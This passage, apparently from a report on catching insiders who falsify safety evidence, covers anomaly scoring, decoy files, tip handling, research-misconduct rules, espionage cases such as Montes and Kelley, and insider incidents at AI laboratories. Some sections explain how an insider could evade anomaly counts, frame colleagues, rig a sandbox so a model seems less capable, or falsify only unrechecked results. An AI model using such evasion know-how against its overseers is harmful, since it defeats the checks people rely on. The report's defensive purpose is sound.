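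The guidance is expert advice drawn from past cases, and no trial has compared investigations that follow it with those that don't. A blinded reviewer may miss a detail that only makes sense in context, so the reviewer should see the context after recording a judgement.

### Lucy Letby

Experts still disagree about the case of Lucy Letby, a nurse who cared for newborns at the Countess of Chester Hospital in England. She is serving 15 whole-life terms for murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others, and the Court of Appeal has refused her permission to appeal.

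Statisticians and other critics have questioned how the prosecution used data about her shifts. The Justice Gap, a legal magazine, reports the argument that the shift chart left out events that happened when she was off duty. It cites the medical journalist Phil Hammond, who counted at least 35 other deaths or collapses that he thought the chart should have included. If the critics are right, the chart has the same fault as the count that included borderline reports only when they came from the suspect.

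Besides the chart, the prosecution relied on medical evidence about individual babies, including expert testimony that someone had poisoned two of them with insulin. The jury also saw handwritten notes, which included "I AM EVIL I DID THIS" and "I haven't done anything wrong". Hughes reports in *What if Lucy Letby is innocent?* that prosecutors called the notes an admission, while the defence attributed them to the anguish of being under suspicion. An international panel of specialists has since reviewed the medical records and said it found no evidence of murder.

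In September 2026 the chair of a public inquiry found "failure at all levels" at the hospital and concluded that some of the killings could have been prevented, according to CBS News' *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented* (2026). The inquiry's questions included whether the hospital should have raised concerns about its data earlier. But the Royal Statistical Society corrected its *RSS statement on the statistical aspects of the Lucy Letby case* to withdraw the claim that the inquiry would look at the use of statistics in trials, so the inquiry's findings don't resolve the argument about the chart.

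Letby's lawyers have applied to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send a case back to the Court of Appeal. In November 2026 they called for an urgent review after reports that a hospital trust had stopped the prosecution's insulin expert from treating children while the trial was under way. According to IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns*, the defence was not told, and the Crown Prosecution Service says it didn't know either. A tribunal had ordered supervision of the expert's clinical work rather than suspending him. The Commission has not announced a decision, and the convictions stand.

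### Adding up weak signals

The investigators in these cases made mistakes in how they collected and interpreted a cluster. A computer-security study from November 2026 suggests that adding up weak signals about one person still works better than looking at each signal alone, at least in a simulation.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated an organisation of 200 people with 35 kinds of log and about 415,000 recorded events a day. The simulation included 26 types of attack, along with innocent activity that resembled them, such as engineers responding to an emergency. Because analysts can read only so many alerts, the paper measured the share of attacks each method found before reaching ten false positives a day.

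The method that combines signals gives each person, device or account a risk score between 0 and 1. Each new signal of weight *w* raises the score *r*:

new *r* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

Canale recommends a version that gives rarer signals more weight. It divides each signal's score by 1 + *f*/10, where *f* is the number of times a day that the signal's rule fires. A signal with a score of 0.7 from a rule that fires ten times a day has a weight of 0.35. Three of these in quick succession raise a person's risk from 0 to 0.35, then 0.58, then 0.73, which passes the alert level of 0.7. If the rule fires 90 times a day, each signal has a weight of 0.07, and three of them raise the risk to about 0.2.

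| Method | False positives a day at its normal setting | Attacks found within ten false positives a day |
|---|---|---|
| Separate alerts from known-bad patterns | 4,640 | 0% |
| Separate rules, tuned to ignore routine activity | 62 | 52% |
| Signals combined by identity, weighted by rarity | 30 | 49% |
| The same, using the tuned rules | 11 | 63% |
| The same, with risk also spreading to linked identities | 19 | 71% |

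In the fairest comparison, between the two methods that used tuned rules without spreading risk, combining signals raised detection from 52% to 63%. This gain is useful but much smaller than the gap between combined signals and raw alerts. The way of combining signals also mattered a great deal. Simply adding the scores found only 2% of attacks within the limit, and the formula above without the rarity weighting found 10%. A safety team that counts every minor oddity as one point is using a method close to the worst in the study.

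Canale also tested bundles of three faint anomalies around one identity, which is close to the case of an insider whose reports are each only slightly odd. The rarity-weighted method detected 70% of these bundles at its normal setting. When limited to ten false positives a day, it detected 37% of all attacks in that experiment, while separate alerts detected none.

Results like these are unlikely in a real office. The simulated organisation had about 35 attacks a day, far more than a real one of its size. If a real organisation had one attack a month and the best flat method still produced ten false positives a day, only about one alert in 480 would be true. Performance also fell sharply on attack types the rules had not been designed for, from 97% to 30% for the method that spreads risk between identities. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's systems detected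 the planted attackers within the limit only once.

The study simulated intrusions, thefts and abuses of access, so it offers little direct evidence about false reports. Its scores also lost half their value every six hours. When Canale lengthened this half-life from one hour to 24, false positives rose from 9.7 to 120 a day. Detecting a technician who files one false report a month would require a much longer half-life, which would also let more innocent anomalies accumulate in everyone else's scores.

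### Counting contacts with decoys

A honeypot is a decoy file or system that nobody needs for their work, so innocent people should rarely touch it. For example, a safety team could create a file that appears to list next month's rechecks and record who opens it. A compromised insider would have a reason to open it, to learn which results are safe to falsify. A curious or lost colleague might open it too, so the team has to decide how many contacts with honeypots justify a flag.

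Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Suspicion Adds Up*, modelled this decision mathematically. In the simplest version, a person's second contact with any decoy triggers a flag. With *n* decoys, a person makes a first contact at the rate *r*₁ = *n*λ, where λ is the rate for each unvisited decoy. The second contact comes at the rate *r*₂ = (*n* − 1)λ + λ′, where λ′ is the rate of returning to the decoy already visited. If the two rates differ, the chance of a flag within a period *T* is:

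1 − (*r*₂e^(−*r*₁*T*) − *r*₁e^(−*r*₂*T*)) / (*r*₂ − *r*₁)

With four decoys and two weeks of monitoring, an innocent employee with a first-contact rate of 0.1 a week for each decoy and a return rate of 0.05 has a 17% chance of being flagged. An insider with rates of 0.5 and 2 has a 96% chance. In an office of 200 people with one insider, about 34 innocent people would be flagged, and fewer than 3% of flags would be correct.

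Requiring three contacts instead of two reduces false flags if nothing else changes, but it also lets more insiders through. To compensate, a team may add decoys or monitor for longer, which gives innocent people more chances to make contact. In one scenario, Mehrani and colleagues required a 99% chance of catching the insider. The two-contact rule could achieve this with one decoy and a 14% chance of flagging each innocent person, while the three-contact rule needed two decoys and raised the chance of a false flag to 22%.

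In other scenarios the three-contact rule produced no false flags, but only because the researchers assumed that an innocent person never touches the same decoy three times. A badly named folder on a shared drive could easily break that assumption.

The model also assumes that each person is either innocent or malicious for the whole period, that contact rates stay constant for a given history of visits, and that contacts with different decoys are independent. Its cost calculation assumes exactly one malicious insider. The contact rates are illustrative, and the insider's is always at least as high as an innocent employee's. An insider who has heard about the decoys may avoid them, in which case more contacts would be evidence of innocence. Before adopting a threshold, a team could measure how often its staff contact the decoys by accident in an ordinary month.

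### An insider who knows about the count

An insider who knows that the team counts anomalies can space out her falsehoods. If she adds only one anomaly a year to the one that an innocent person averages, she has about a 5% chance of reaching five in a year. Counting over five years helps a little, though the team would be relying on her reports throughout. An innocent person would average five anomalies in that time and she would average ten, so a threshold of 12 would have a 30% chance of flagging her and would also flag about 1.1 of the 200 innocent people on average.

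She could also divide her false reports among several channels, so that no single laboratory or gauge stands out. Counting anomalous reports by person could still identify her, but only if the records show who handled each report. This would fail if she persuaded colleagues to submit the reports for her.

Other insiders produce reports that are too smooth. Someone who invents all her readings may have no anomalies at all, like the fraudulent clinic that never reported a minor side effect. But 37% of innocent people in the example also have no anomalies in a given year, so one clean year is not a useful sign of fabrication. Only about 1.3 of 200 innocent people would have five clean years in a row, and they might simply be careful or have easy cases. Examining the variation within each report would usually be quicker than waiting for several clean years.

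The insider may also be able to frame a colleague. If she can tamper with three of his reports in a year, he needs only two anomalies of his own to reach five, and his chance of reaching five rises from 0.37% to 26%. She might achieve a similar effect without tampering, by reporting his ordinary mistakes and ignoring everyone else's. An adversary's reports can turn suspicion on the wrong person, as when the CIA rejected Fedorenko, a genuine volunteer, after warnings from a KGB plant.

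A team can record who discovered each anomaly as well as who filed the report. If one colleague found four of five anomalies, someone else should check a random sample of reports from the whole office. The team should also find out who could have altered the reports after submission. Methods that raise people's risk scores because of their links to a suspect need particular care, because anyone who worked with the insider will come under some suspicion.

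### From rechecking a report to investigating a person

How much evidence a team needs depends on what it plans to do with it. A response is worthwhile if

*p* > *h* / (*h* + *b*)

where *p* is the chance that the person is the insider, *h* is the harm the response does if she is innocent, and *b* is the benefit if she isn't. Repeating a few tests without naming anyone does very little harm. If the benefit is 100 times the harm, a 1% chance is enough. If investigating an innocent person does a fifth as much harm as catching an insider does good, the chance has to exceed about 17%. People will disagree about these weights, but choosing them in advance prevents a manager from choosing them to suit a particular suspect.

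The following thresholds are an inference from the worked example, and an office with different rates would need different ones.

| What the team has found | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Three or four anomalies from one person or channel | Repeat the tests blind, without naming anyone |
| Five or more, after adjusting for workload and difficulty | Have an outsider redo the comparison, swap gauges or cases, and get a second person to repeat new tests |
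| Repeat tests show that several reports were false | Stop relying on that person's or channel's unconfirmed results, recheck older ones and preserve the records |
| Evidence that a particular person falsified a report knowingly | Investigate the person |

The lowest threshold is manageable because, in an office with one insider, only about 57 of the year's 10,000 reports would be anomalies from people with three or more. Whatever the count, if a safety problem could be serious, the team can also delay the product's approval until it has repeated the test, without accusing anyone.

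Someone outside the office should mix the suspect reports with perhaps three times as many from the suspected person's colleagues and remove all the names, so that whoever repeats the tests doesn't know which are which. The team's existing random rechecks will show how often ordinary reports fail to replicate.

Blind repeats can clear someone as well as incriminate her. Suppose that 80% of an insider's anomalous reports turn out to be false, compared with 10% of an innocent person's, which are honest errors. A technician has just reached the threshold of five anomalous reports, and after allowing for what else it knows about her, the team puts the chance that she is the insider at 7%. If three of the five reports prove false, the chance rises to about 66%. If none does, it falls to about 1 in 25,000, and the team can drop the matter without ever having investigated her.

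Three false reports from one technician don't prove that she lied, since a faulty gauge or poor training could have produced all three. A sixth or seventh anomaly would raise the odds that she lied, but it still wouldn't show whether she knew the reports were false. The team should investigate her when it has evidence that an honest mistake would be unlikely to produce, such as Dookhan's forged initials or the deposits that followed Ames's lunches. A reading changed after the test, from an account the team can show she controlled, would also qualify.

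## Receiving reports about a colleague and investigating them

A colleague is often the first to notice forged initials or a reading changed after the test. This helps the safety team only if the colleague reports the problem and the organisation investigates it competently.

### How many frauds come to light through tips

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about cases they have investigated. According to ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026*, which covers 2,402 cases, 43% of frauds were first detected through a tip, 15% through internal audit and 13% through management review. No other method accounted for more than 5%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and most of the others came from customers, vendors or anonymous sources.

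These figures cover only detected frauds. ACFE asked each examiner for the largest case they had investigated since January 2024, and accepted only completed cases in which the examiner was reasonably sure who committed the fraud. If organisations caught one fraud in five, tips would expose only about 9% of all frauds. Nobody knows what proportion organisations actually catch, and the frauds that stay hidden are probably the ones colleagues had the least chance to see.

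The sample also leaves out every tip about an innocent person, so it can't show how often tips are right. ACFE defines occupational fraud as misusing an employer's resources for personal enrichment, so Elaine Thomas's falsification of steel tests, which a judge attributed to pride, might not have counted.

Organisations with a hotline or other formal reporting channel had a median loss of $100,000 and took a median of 11 months to detect the fraud, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. This is mildly encouraging, but organisations that set up hotlines are also more likely to have auditors and fraud training, which could account for some of the difference.

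### What a reporting channel needs

When people report a fraud outside the formal channels, they most often go first to their direct supervisor, as they did in 32% of such cases in ACFE's survey. That works badly if the supervisor is the suspect or earns a bonus from the suspect's results. An organisation therefore needs several reporting routes, with at least one outside the suspect's chain of command, such as an audit committee or an outside lawyer. Diederik Stapel, for example, was a dean, so his junior colleagues could hardly have reported their doubts about him to that office. Supervisors also need to know to pass reports on rather than question people themselves.

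Universities and other institutions that receive research money from the US Public Health Service must follow common rules for handling accusations of research misconduct. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issues the rules, and its Office of Research Integrity oversees them. The latest version, HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), applies to allegations that an institution receives from January 2026 onward. It covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and much of it would suit a safety team.

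HHS tells institutions to reveal the names of accusers, accused and witnesses only to people who need to know, until the institution reaches a final decision. Whoever runs a reporting channel should promise about that much confidentiality and no more. In a small laboratory, the suspect may guess who reported her from the details of the allegation alone. Investigators can make guessing harder by examining several people's work at once, as Annie Dookhan's supervisor did when he audited two other chemists along with her.

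Institutions must also take all reasonable and practical steps to protect people who make good-faith reports, witnesses, and investigating committee members. Retaliation is harder to recognise when it takes the form of bad shifts or lukewarm appraisals rather than dismissal. As a precaution, somebody outside the department could review how managers treat the reporter over the following year or two.

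Separate reports are worth much more if somebody can connect them. Suppose that 1 employee in 1,000 is compromised, and that colleagues are 20 times as likely to report a compromised employee as an uncompromised one. One report raises the chance that the employee is compromised to about 2%, and a second, independent report raises it to about 29%. If the reports go to two managers who never speak, each will put the chance at only 2% and may reasonably do nothing. A central log solves this, provided it records how each reporter knows what he claims. If the second reporter only heard the story from the first, the chance is still about 2%.

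Some reports will be mistaken. HHS protects people who reasonably believed their allegation given what they knew at the time, but not those who knew of, or recklessly disregarded, information that would negate it. Nearly everyone with something useful to report is less than certain, and they would soon stop reporting to an employer that punished honest mistakes.

Malicious reports are harder to handle, because a person with a grudge may still be right. An investigator at the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) once looked into a warning about an analyst, Ana Montes. He concluded that it came from an employee on loan to the FBI who simply disliked her, and that the FBI was not investigating her at the time of the warning. Montes was in fact a Cuban spy. A grudge is a reason to ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the reporter's word, but not to dismiss the report.

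### The colleague who reported Ana Montes

Cuban intelligence recruited Montes in 1984, and she joined the DIA the following year. She became a leading analyst on Cuba, so she was supplying American officials with evidence about the Cuban government while secretly working for it. In February 1996, Cuban fighter jets shot down two planes flown by Brothers to the Rescue, a Miami-based group of Cuban exiles. The Pentagon formed a task force to deal with the crisis and brought in Montes as an expert for about two weeks.

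According to the *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), by the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG), a colleague reported Montes to the DIA in April 1996. He knew that she opposed US policy on Cuba. The day before the planes were lost, she had arranged for officials to meet representatives of a Washington think tank that had organised a recent visit to Cuba. Shortly afterwards, one of the representatives told the press that the US government shared the blame. The colleague suspected that Cuban intelligence had orchestrated this with Montes's help to influence American opinion. He had also heard that she took a phone call at the Pentagon during the crisis, became agitated and left early.

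All of this could be innocent. Analysts disagree with policy and arrange meetings with think tanks, and Montes said she left the Pentagon because she was exhausted. A DIA investigator interviewed her on 13 November, about seven months after the report. At first she thought he was routinely reviewing her security clearance. When she realised he was asking about the shootdown, she relaxed and answered his questions satisfactorily. Other officials confirmed what she said about the meeting, and the investigator could not substantiate the allegations.

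Those checks were sensible, but they mostly tested whether the meeting was innocent, and Montes could have arranged a proper meeting and still been a spy. The routine review of her clearance, which ended in March 1997, also found no concerns, and she later gained access to more secret programmes. George Tenet, then deputy director of central intelligence, gave her one of the highest awards in US intelligence.

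By April 1998 the FBI and other agencies were looking for an unidentified Cuban agent. An important lead was that the agent had travelled to Guantánamo Bay, the US naval base in Cuba, but the military routinely destroyed the relevant passenger records after six months. Officials initially thought the agent probably worked for the CIA. An FBI supervisor said his investigators were eliminating leads one by one and had not yet reached the Defense Department. The DIA was briefing Pentagon leaders about Montes by November 2000, and the FBI arrested her in September 2001.

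For about two years, nobody seems to have connected the DIA's old report about a Cuba analyst with the FBI's partial description of a Cuban agent. DoD OIG attributed the poor exchange of information to indifferent managers, rivalry between agencies, personal animosity and ignorance of one another's responsibilities. It also found that the DIA had no standard procedures for counterintelligence inquiries.

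An organisation should therefore record an unsubstantiated report as unsubstantiated and note what the investigator did and didn't test. HHS similarly requires an institution that decides not to pursue an allegation to document its reasons well enough for the Office of Research Integrity to review them later, and to keep the file for seven years, which would have been long enough in Montes's case.

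If reports are kept, an old accusation can continue to harm an innocent person. To limit this harm, only the keeper of the log should be able to see past reports, and should disclose one only when a new report or an outside inquiry makes it relevant. Promotion panels should never see them.

### Before the suspect knows

Suppose a colleague reports that a technician has been changing failed strength readings to passes. Before the technician learns of the report, the investigator should secure the evidence, including the instrument files, their edit history, the login records and any remaining specimens. HHS tells institutions to secure evidence before or when they notify the accused, whenever possible, and to inventory what they take. If several people share an instrument, a copy of its data is enough, provided the copy is equally good as evidence.

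HHS treats it as evidence of misconduct if a researcher knowingly destroys relevant records after hearing of the allegation, or claims to have them and refuses to produce them. But the records themselves are better evidence than their absence, which is one reason to secure them early. Doing so also protects the technician, because nobody can alter them later to make her look guilty. The colleague who reported her should have no part in collecting them.

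The investigator should then list the innocent explanations and work out what evidence to expect if each were true. The technician may have been correcting readings from a gauge that everyone knew read low. In that case, her colleagues should have made similar corrections, and some of her changes should have affected readings that had already passed. If she shared her password, other people may have made the changes. The investigator should write the list before examining the files, because someone who has already found something suspicious will be less inclined to think of innocent reasons for it.

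Next, somebody should repeat the disputed tests blind, as with any cluster of anomalies. If the steel proves as strong as she reported, the allegation is weaker, though she may still have broken the rules by changing a record.

At this stage, perhaps three people need to know the technician's name: whoever received the report, whoever copied the records and a technical expert. The investigator should add others only when a question requires their help, and record when each person learned of the suspicion. If the technician suddenly starts deleting files, that record will help to identify a leak. The US agencies kept their suspicion of Montes secret among a much larger group. She said in 2004 that nobody at the DIA had ever told her of any suspicion, although she noticed people following her in the week before her arrest.

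Secrecy can also make the investigation fail, as the search for the Cuban agent showed. An investigator can often avoid this by describing the anomaly without naming the colleague. For example, he could ask other laboratories whether their gauges of the same model read low.

The organisation also has to decide how long to leave a suspect in place. In August 2001 officials wanted to reduce Montes's access without alerting her, and to set a time limit on the FBI's investigation. The FBI wanted to watch her longer, in case she led it to other Cuban agents. After the attacks of 11 September, the DIA's director refused to wait, because he wanted the case resolved before the United States began bombing Afghanistan. A safety team has an easier choice, because the technician can keep working while someone else repeats each of her tests before anyone relies on the result.

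### What an interview can reveal

People are poor at telling from someone's manner whether she is lying. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo combined the results of studies involving more than 24,000 judges. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

At those rates, an interviewer will believe 53% of liars and 61% of honest people, so being believed has a likelihood ratio of about 0.87 for lying. If a colleague's report had raised the chance that an employee is compromised to 1 in 51, a convincing interview would lower it only to about 1 in 58. Disbelief is hardly more useful, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. An investigator should give almost no weight to whether a suspect seemed nervous or, like Montes, relaxed.

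Interviewers do better when they have evidence and hold it back at first, an approach psychologists call the strategic use of evidence. The interviewer first asks for an open-ended account. He then asks questions that would allow an honest person to explain the evidence, without revealing that he has it. He discloses it only after those questions, and then asks about any contradictions.

Suppose the log shows that somebody used the technician's account to change a reading at 7.40 on Tuesday evening. The interviewer could ask what she did on Tuesday, who else uses her account and when she corrects readings. An honest technician who stayed late to correct a gauge error has good reason to mention it, while a dishonest one may say that she left at five and has never changed a reading. If the interviewer shows her the log first, either could say that she was correcting an error.

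Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2006), in *Strategic use of evidence during police interviews*, tested this approach on 82 police trainees, who each interviewed a mock suspect. Trainees who had learned the technique judged about 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for the others. Lying suspects contradicted the evidence more often when the interviewer had learned the technique.

This is a large improvement, but it comes from a small experiment with a staged offence, in which the suspects had little to lose. A compromised insider may have months to prepare a story that fits whatever the investigator could plausibly know. Honest people also contradict the records when they misremember an ordinary day, so the interview should take place soon after the event. The interviewer also needs independent evidence to hold back.

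Fairness also limits how long the interviewer can withhold evidence. HHS requires institutions to notify the accused in writing by the time an inquiry begins, and to let her see the evidence before a final decision. The interviewer can still save a particular log entry for late in an interview.

During a full investigation, HHS requires institutions to record and transcribe every interview and let each interviewee correct the transcript. The accused may not attend the witnesses' interviews, but the institution must give her the transcripts. HHS also proposed transcribing interviews at the earlier stages, but dropped the idea after commenters warned it could discourage people from reporting.

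### Deciding, and correcting earlier decisions

HHS divides the process into three stages, so that institutions can drop weak allegations before they do much harm:

| Stage | What the institution has to decide | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Does the allegation fall under the rules, and is it credible and specific enough to check? | Prompt, with no fixed limit |
| Inquiry | Might the allegation have substance? | 90 days |
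| Investigation | Did misconduct occur, and who committed it? | 180 days |

Institutions can take more than 90 days for an inquiry if they explain why, but they need permission to take more than 180 days for an investigation. They may not make a finding of misconduct at the inquiry stage, however strong the evidence looks.

A finding of misconduct requires a significant departure from accepted practice, committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The institution must show that this more likely than not happened. If every case only just met that standard, nearly half of the people found guilty could be innocent. An organisation may therefore want stronger evidence before it dismisses someone, but it shouldn't wait for that evidence to stop relying on the result in question.

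HHS allows institutions to acknowledge that published data may be unreliable while keeping the identity of the accused confidential. If investigators find misconduct, they must list in their report the publications that need correction or retraction. A safety team should likewise trace every approval that depended on the technician's readings, including those from before the first known false one. In Montes's case, officials began a formal damage assessment in April 2002 and published it in January 2005, more than three years after her arrest. A team with products in use should first review the approvals of those whose failure could hurt someone, and tell customers about them before it finishes the rest.

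### How suspicion settled on Brian Kelley

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in February 2001. For several years before the arrest, the FBI was convinced that the spy was Brian Kelley, an innocent CIA officer.

FBI agents tested Kelley much as the CIA had tested Aleksandr Zhomov, the KGB officer who posed as a volunteer. They sent a man to Kelley's home to warn him that he was about to be exposed and to offer him an escape. Kelley reported the visit and passed a polygraph test, but investigators still suspected him, and some took his composure as a sign that he was an exceptionally skilled spy. The CIA put him on leave for well over a year, and agents questioned members of his family. He was cleared only after the FBI obtained material from the KGB's file on its agent, including a recording in which FBI staff recognised Hanssen's voice.

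The polygraph was weak evidence, but Kelley's report of the visit deserved more weight. Suppose that 90% of innocent officers would report such a visit, and that 30% of spies would too, some because they suspected a trap. Kelley's report should then have cut the odds that he was a spy to a third. Investigators who explain away such a report as a master spy's cunning repeat James Angleton's mistake with Soviet defectors.

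A review by the Justice Department's inspector general, which DoD OIG quotes, concluded that the FBI "lost a measure of objectivity" and did not adequately consider other possibilities. CIA staff were well placed to spot weaknesses in the case against Kelley, but they had too little influence to counterbalance the FBI because it did not treat the CIA as an equal partner in the search.

The FBI also looked for the spy mainly in another agency, the CIA. Officials hunting for the Cuban agent also guessed at first that their target worked there. Aldrich Ames's arrest in 1994 may have made it easy to imagine another traitor at the CIA.

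Clearing suspects one by one can't correct the mistake of searching the wrong agency. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a spy is one of 100 equally likely CIA officers, and a 30% chance that he works elsewhere. If investigators correctly clear 99 of the officers, the chance that the last one is the spy is only 0.7 divided by 30.7, or about 2%, because each officer they clear makes it more likely that the spy works elsewhere.

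An organisation can ask a second group to assume that the leading suspect is innocent and find out who else could have supplied the misleading evidence. The group needs access to all the evidence and should include somebody from outside the investigators' department. Before each test, investigators should also write down which results would count in the suspect's favour, and by how much.

### Safeguards for the accused

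HHS gives an accused researcher several protections. The institution has the burden of proof and must consider credible evidence of honest error. Investigators must not have unresolved conflicts of interest, and the official who administers the process may not also make the final decision. The researcher can comment on the inquiry report and then has 30 days to respond to the draft investigation report, with access to the evidence behind it.

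If there is no finding against the accused colleague, the institution must make reasonable efforts to restore her reputation at her request. HHS left this duty out of its proposed revision but put it back after commenters objected. It also dropped a plan that would have let it publish notices about institutions' cases in which it had made no finding itself.

These rules suit a researcher who may have invented data, but early notice would be dangerous if a foreign intelligence service might be directing her. Police or counterintelligence officers may need to investigate such a suspect for months without telling her. An organisation can delay the notice and still keep the other protections. Someone independent of the investigators could review the case every 90 days and decide whether the evidence still justifies keeping the investigation secret.

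If the organisation has to remove someone from sensitive work, it should keep paying her and describe the move in neutral terms. When it clears her, it should say so in writing and give her back her job. It should also use the investigators' record of who learned of the suspicion to tell all of those people that she has been cleared.

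## Human insiders at AI laboratories

When an AI company decides whether to release a model, its safety team relies on results from the engineers and researchers who build and test the model. Anyone who can change the training code, test environment or stored results could mislead the team. Since 2024, courts have dealt with cases against insiders at OpenAI, Google and ByteDance. None of these cases involved lying to a safety team, but the ByteDance case, in which an intern disrupted a research project, comes fairly close.

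### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. They were making a routine check, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

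OpenAI says it used its own AI models to understand the listening device and where it had come from, and that this helped it identify the employee who had planted it (The Korea Times, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*). It has said little about what the models did and did not answer questions for the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man*, so it is hard to judge how much the models contributed.

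In *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, Gioino (2026) explains that the public case against Alfozan depends mainly on cameras and logs. About six weeks before the discovery, he allegedly asked an internal AI tool which meeting rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met. In late September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to work out how to build and encrypt a recorder. Prosecutors have not charged her. The conference room had no camera, but nearby cameras showed him close to it on ten days that month. He was there for more than four hours on 28 September, the day someone compiled the device's software.

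After finding the device, OpenAI put a camera in the room. On 5 October it filmed Alfozan checking behind the television, according to the FBI. That day he also left a bag in a printer room, and security staff found his wallet, identification and a second recording board inside. He later gave the company a list of items he said were stolen from the bag, but the board was not on it.

Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. Many people walk past a conference room, and anyone arranging a meeting might ask how many it seats. Looking behind that particular television is much harder to explain innocently, especially as Alfozan had no authority to use the room. The camera worked somewhat like a decoy file, because only someone who knew about the device had an obvious reason to check on it. OpenAI could use this method because it had kept the discovery from the suspect.

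OpenAI called the device "sophisticated", but the Los Angeles Times reports that the circuit board sells for $24 on Amazon. A safety team shouldn't assume that only a well-funded intelligence service could bug its meetings.

### What prosecutors have and haven't alleged

At first, prosecutors couldn't show that the device had recorded anything, because OpenAI couldn't recover or decrypt any files from the device's memory card. In November, prosecutors reported finding hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. These included dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). If he planted the device on 28 September, as prosecutors allege, he must have made the earlier recordings another way, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed.

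Prosecutors also point to his contacts. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture, and he replied that he would not leave until his stock vested. He had also searched for internal information about OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials. In an October filing quoted in The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, prosecutors left open whether he wanted to advance his own business prospects, help a foreign government or both.

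His lawyers dispute this account. They say he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. Prosecutors treated his one-way ticket to Riyadh as a sign that he planned to flee. The defence replied that he had bought the family's tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for a trip during his paternity leave, according to AP's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*. He also had an interview for US citizenship in November.

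Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October. In mid-November, prosecutors conceded that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, taken trade secrets or worked for another government. By 24 November, a prosecutor had told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Tse released him that week on a $1 million bond, with a GPS ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

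The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and a judge was due to hear the request on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). His lawyer says he is complying with his release conditions, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to seek a delay.

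Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with eavesdropping, but they do not allege that he altered a test or gave anyone false evidence. OpenAI says it has no sign that he improperly accessed model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), source code or customer data. But a different insider who wanted to deceive a safety team could record the meeting where it chooses which results to recheck, then falsify only the others.

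The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, shows how difficult it can be to prove whom an insider was serving. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI infrastructure. In August a judge overturned all the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The theft convictions stand. A safety team that required this kind of proof before it stopped relying on someone's results would wait for years.

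### Who can read the code, and who can change it

Some OpenAI staff had worried about insiders long before Alfozan's arrest. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report that NDTV republished, that employees had raised security problems with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some employees came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

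Their main complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in one large repository. Anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

OpenAI disputes part of this account. It says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository does not contain the model weights or all of the company's code. A spokesperson said the company invests heavily in protecting against insiders, criminals and states. One of the five people also said OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work.

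An insider can steal files with only permission to read them, but usually needs permission to change something to falsify a safety result. If OpenAI responds to the Alfozan case by limiting each project's files to the people working on it, theft will be harder, but fewer people may be able to contradict a false result.

Another complaint in the Reuters report matters more to a safety team. Three people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, isolated environments where researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and the changes were not always checked for security problems. The three were worried about outside attacks, but an insider could also alter a sandbox so that a dangerous action fails, making the model appear less capable than it is. The safety team would see accurate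 records of a rigged test, as Celotex's certifiers did. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

Outsiders can sometimes get the same access as staff. Hacktron AI, a cybersecurity firm, said its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and reached some internal systems, including the main code repository. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks. If an attacker with this kind of access altered a test, the log might show only the name of an innocent employee.

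### Disrupted training at ByteDance

In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern named Tian Keyu for interfering with the training of an AI model. The accounts of what he did come from several sources, some more reliable than others.

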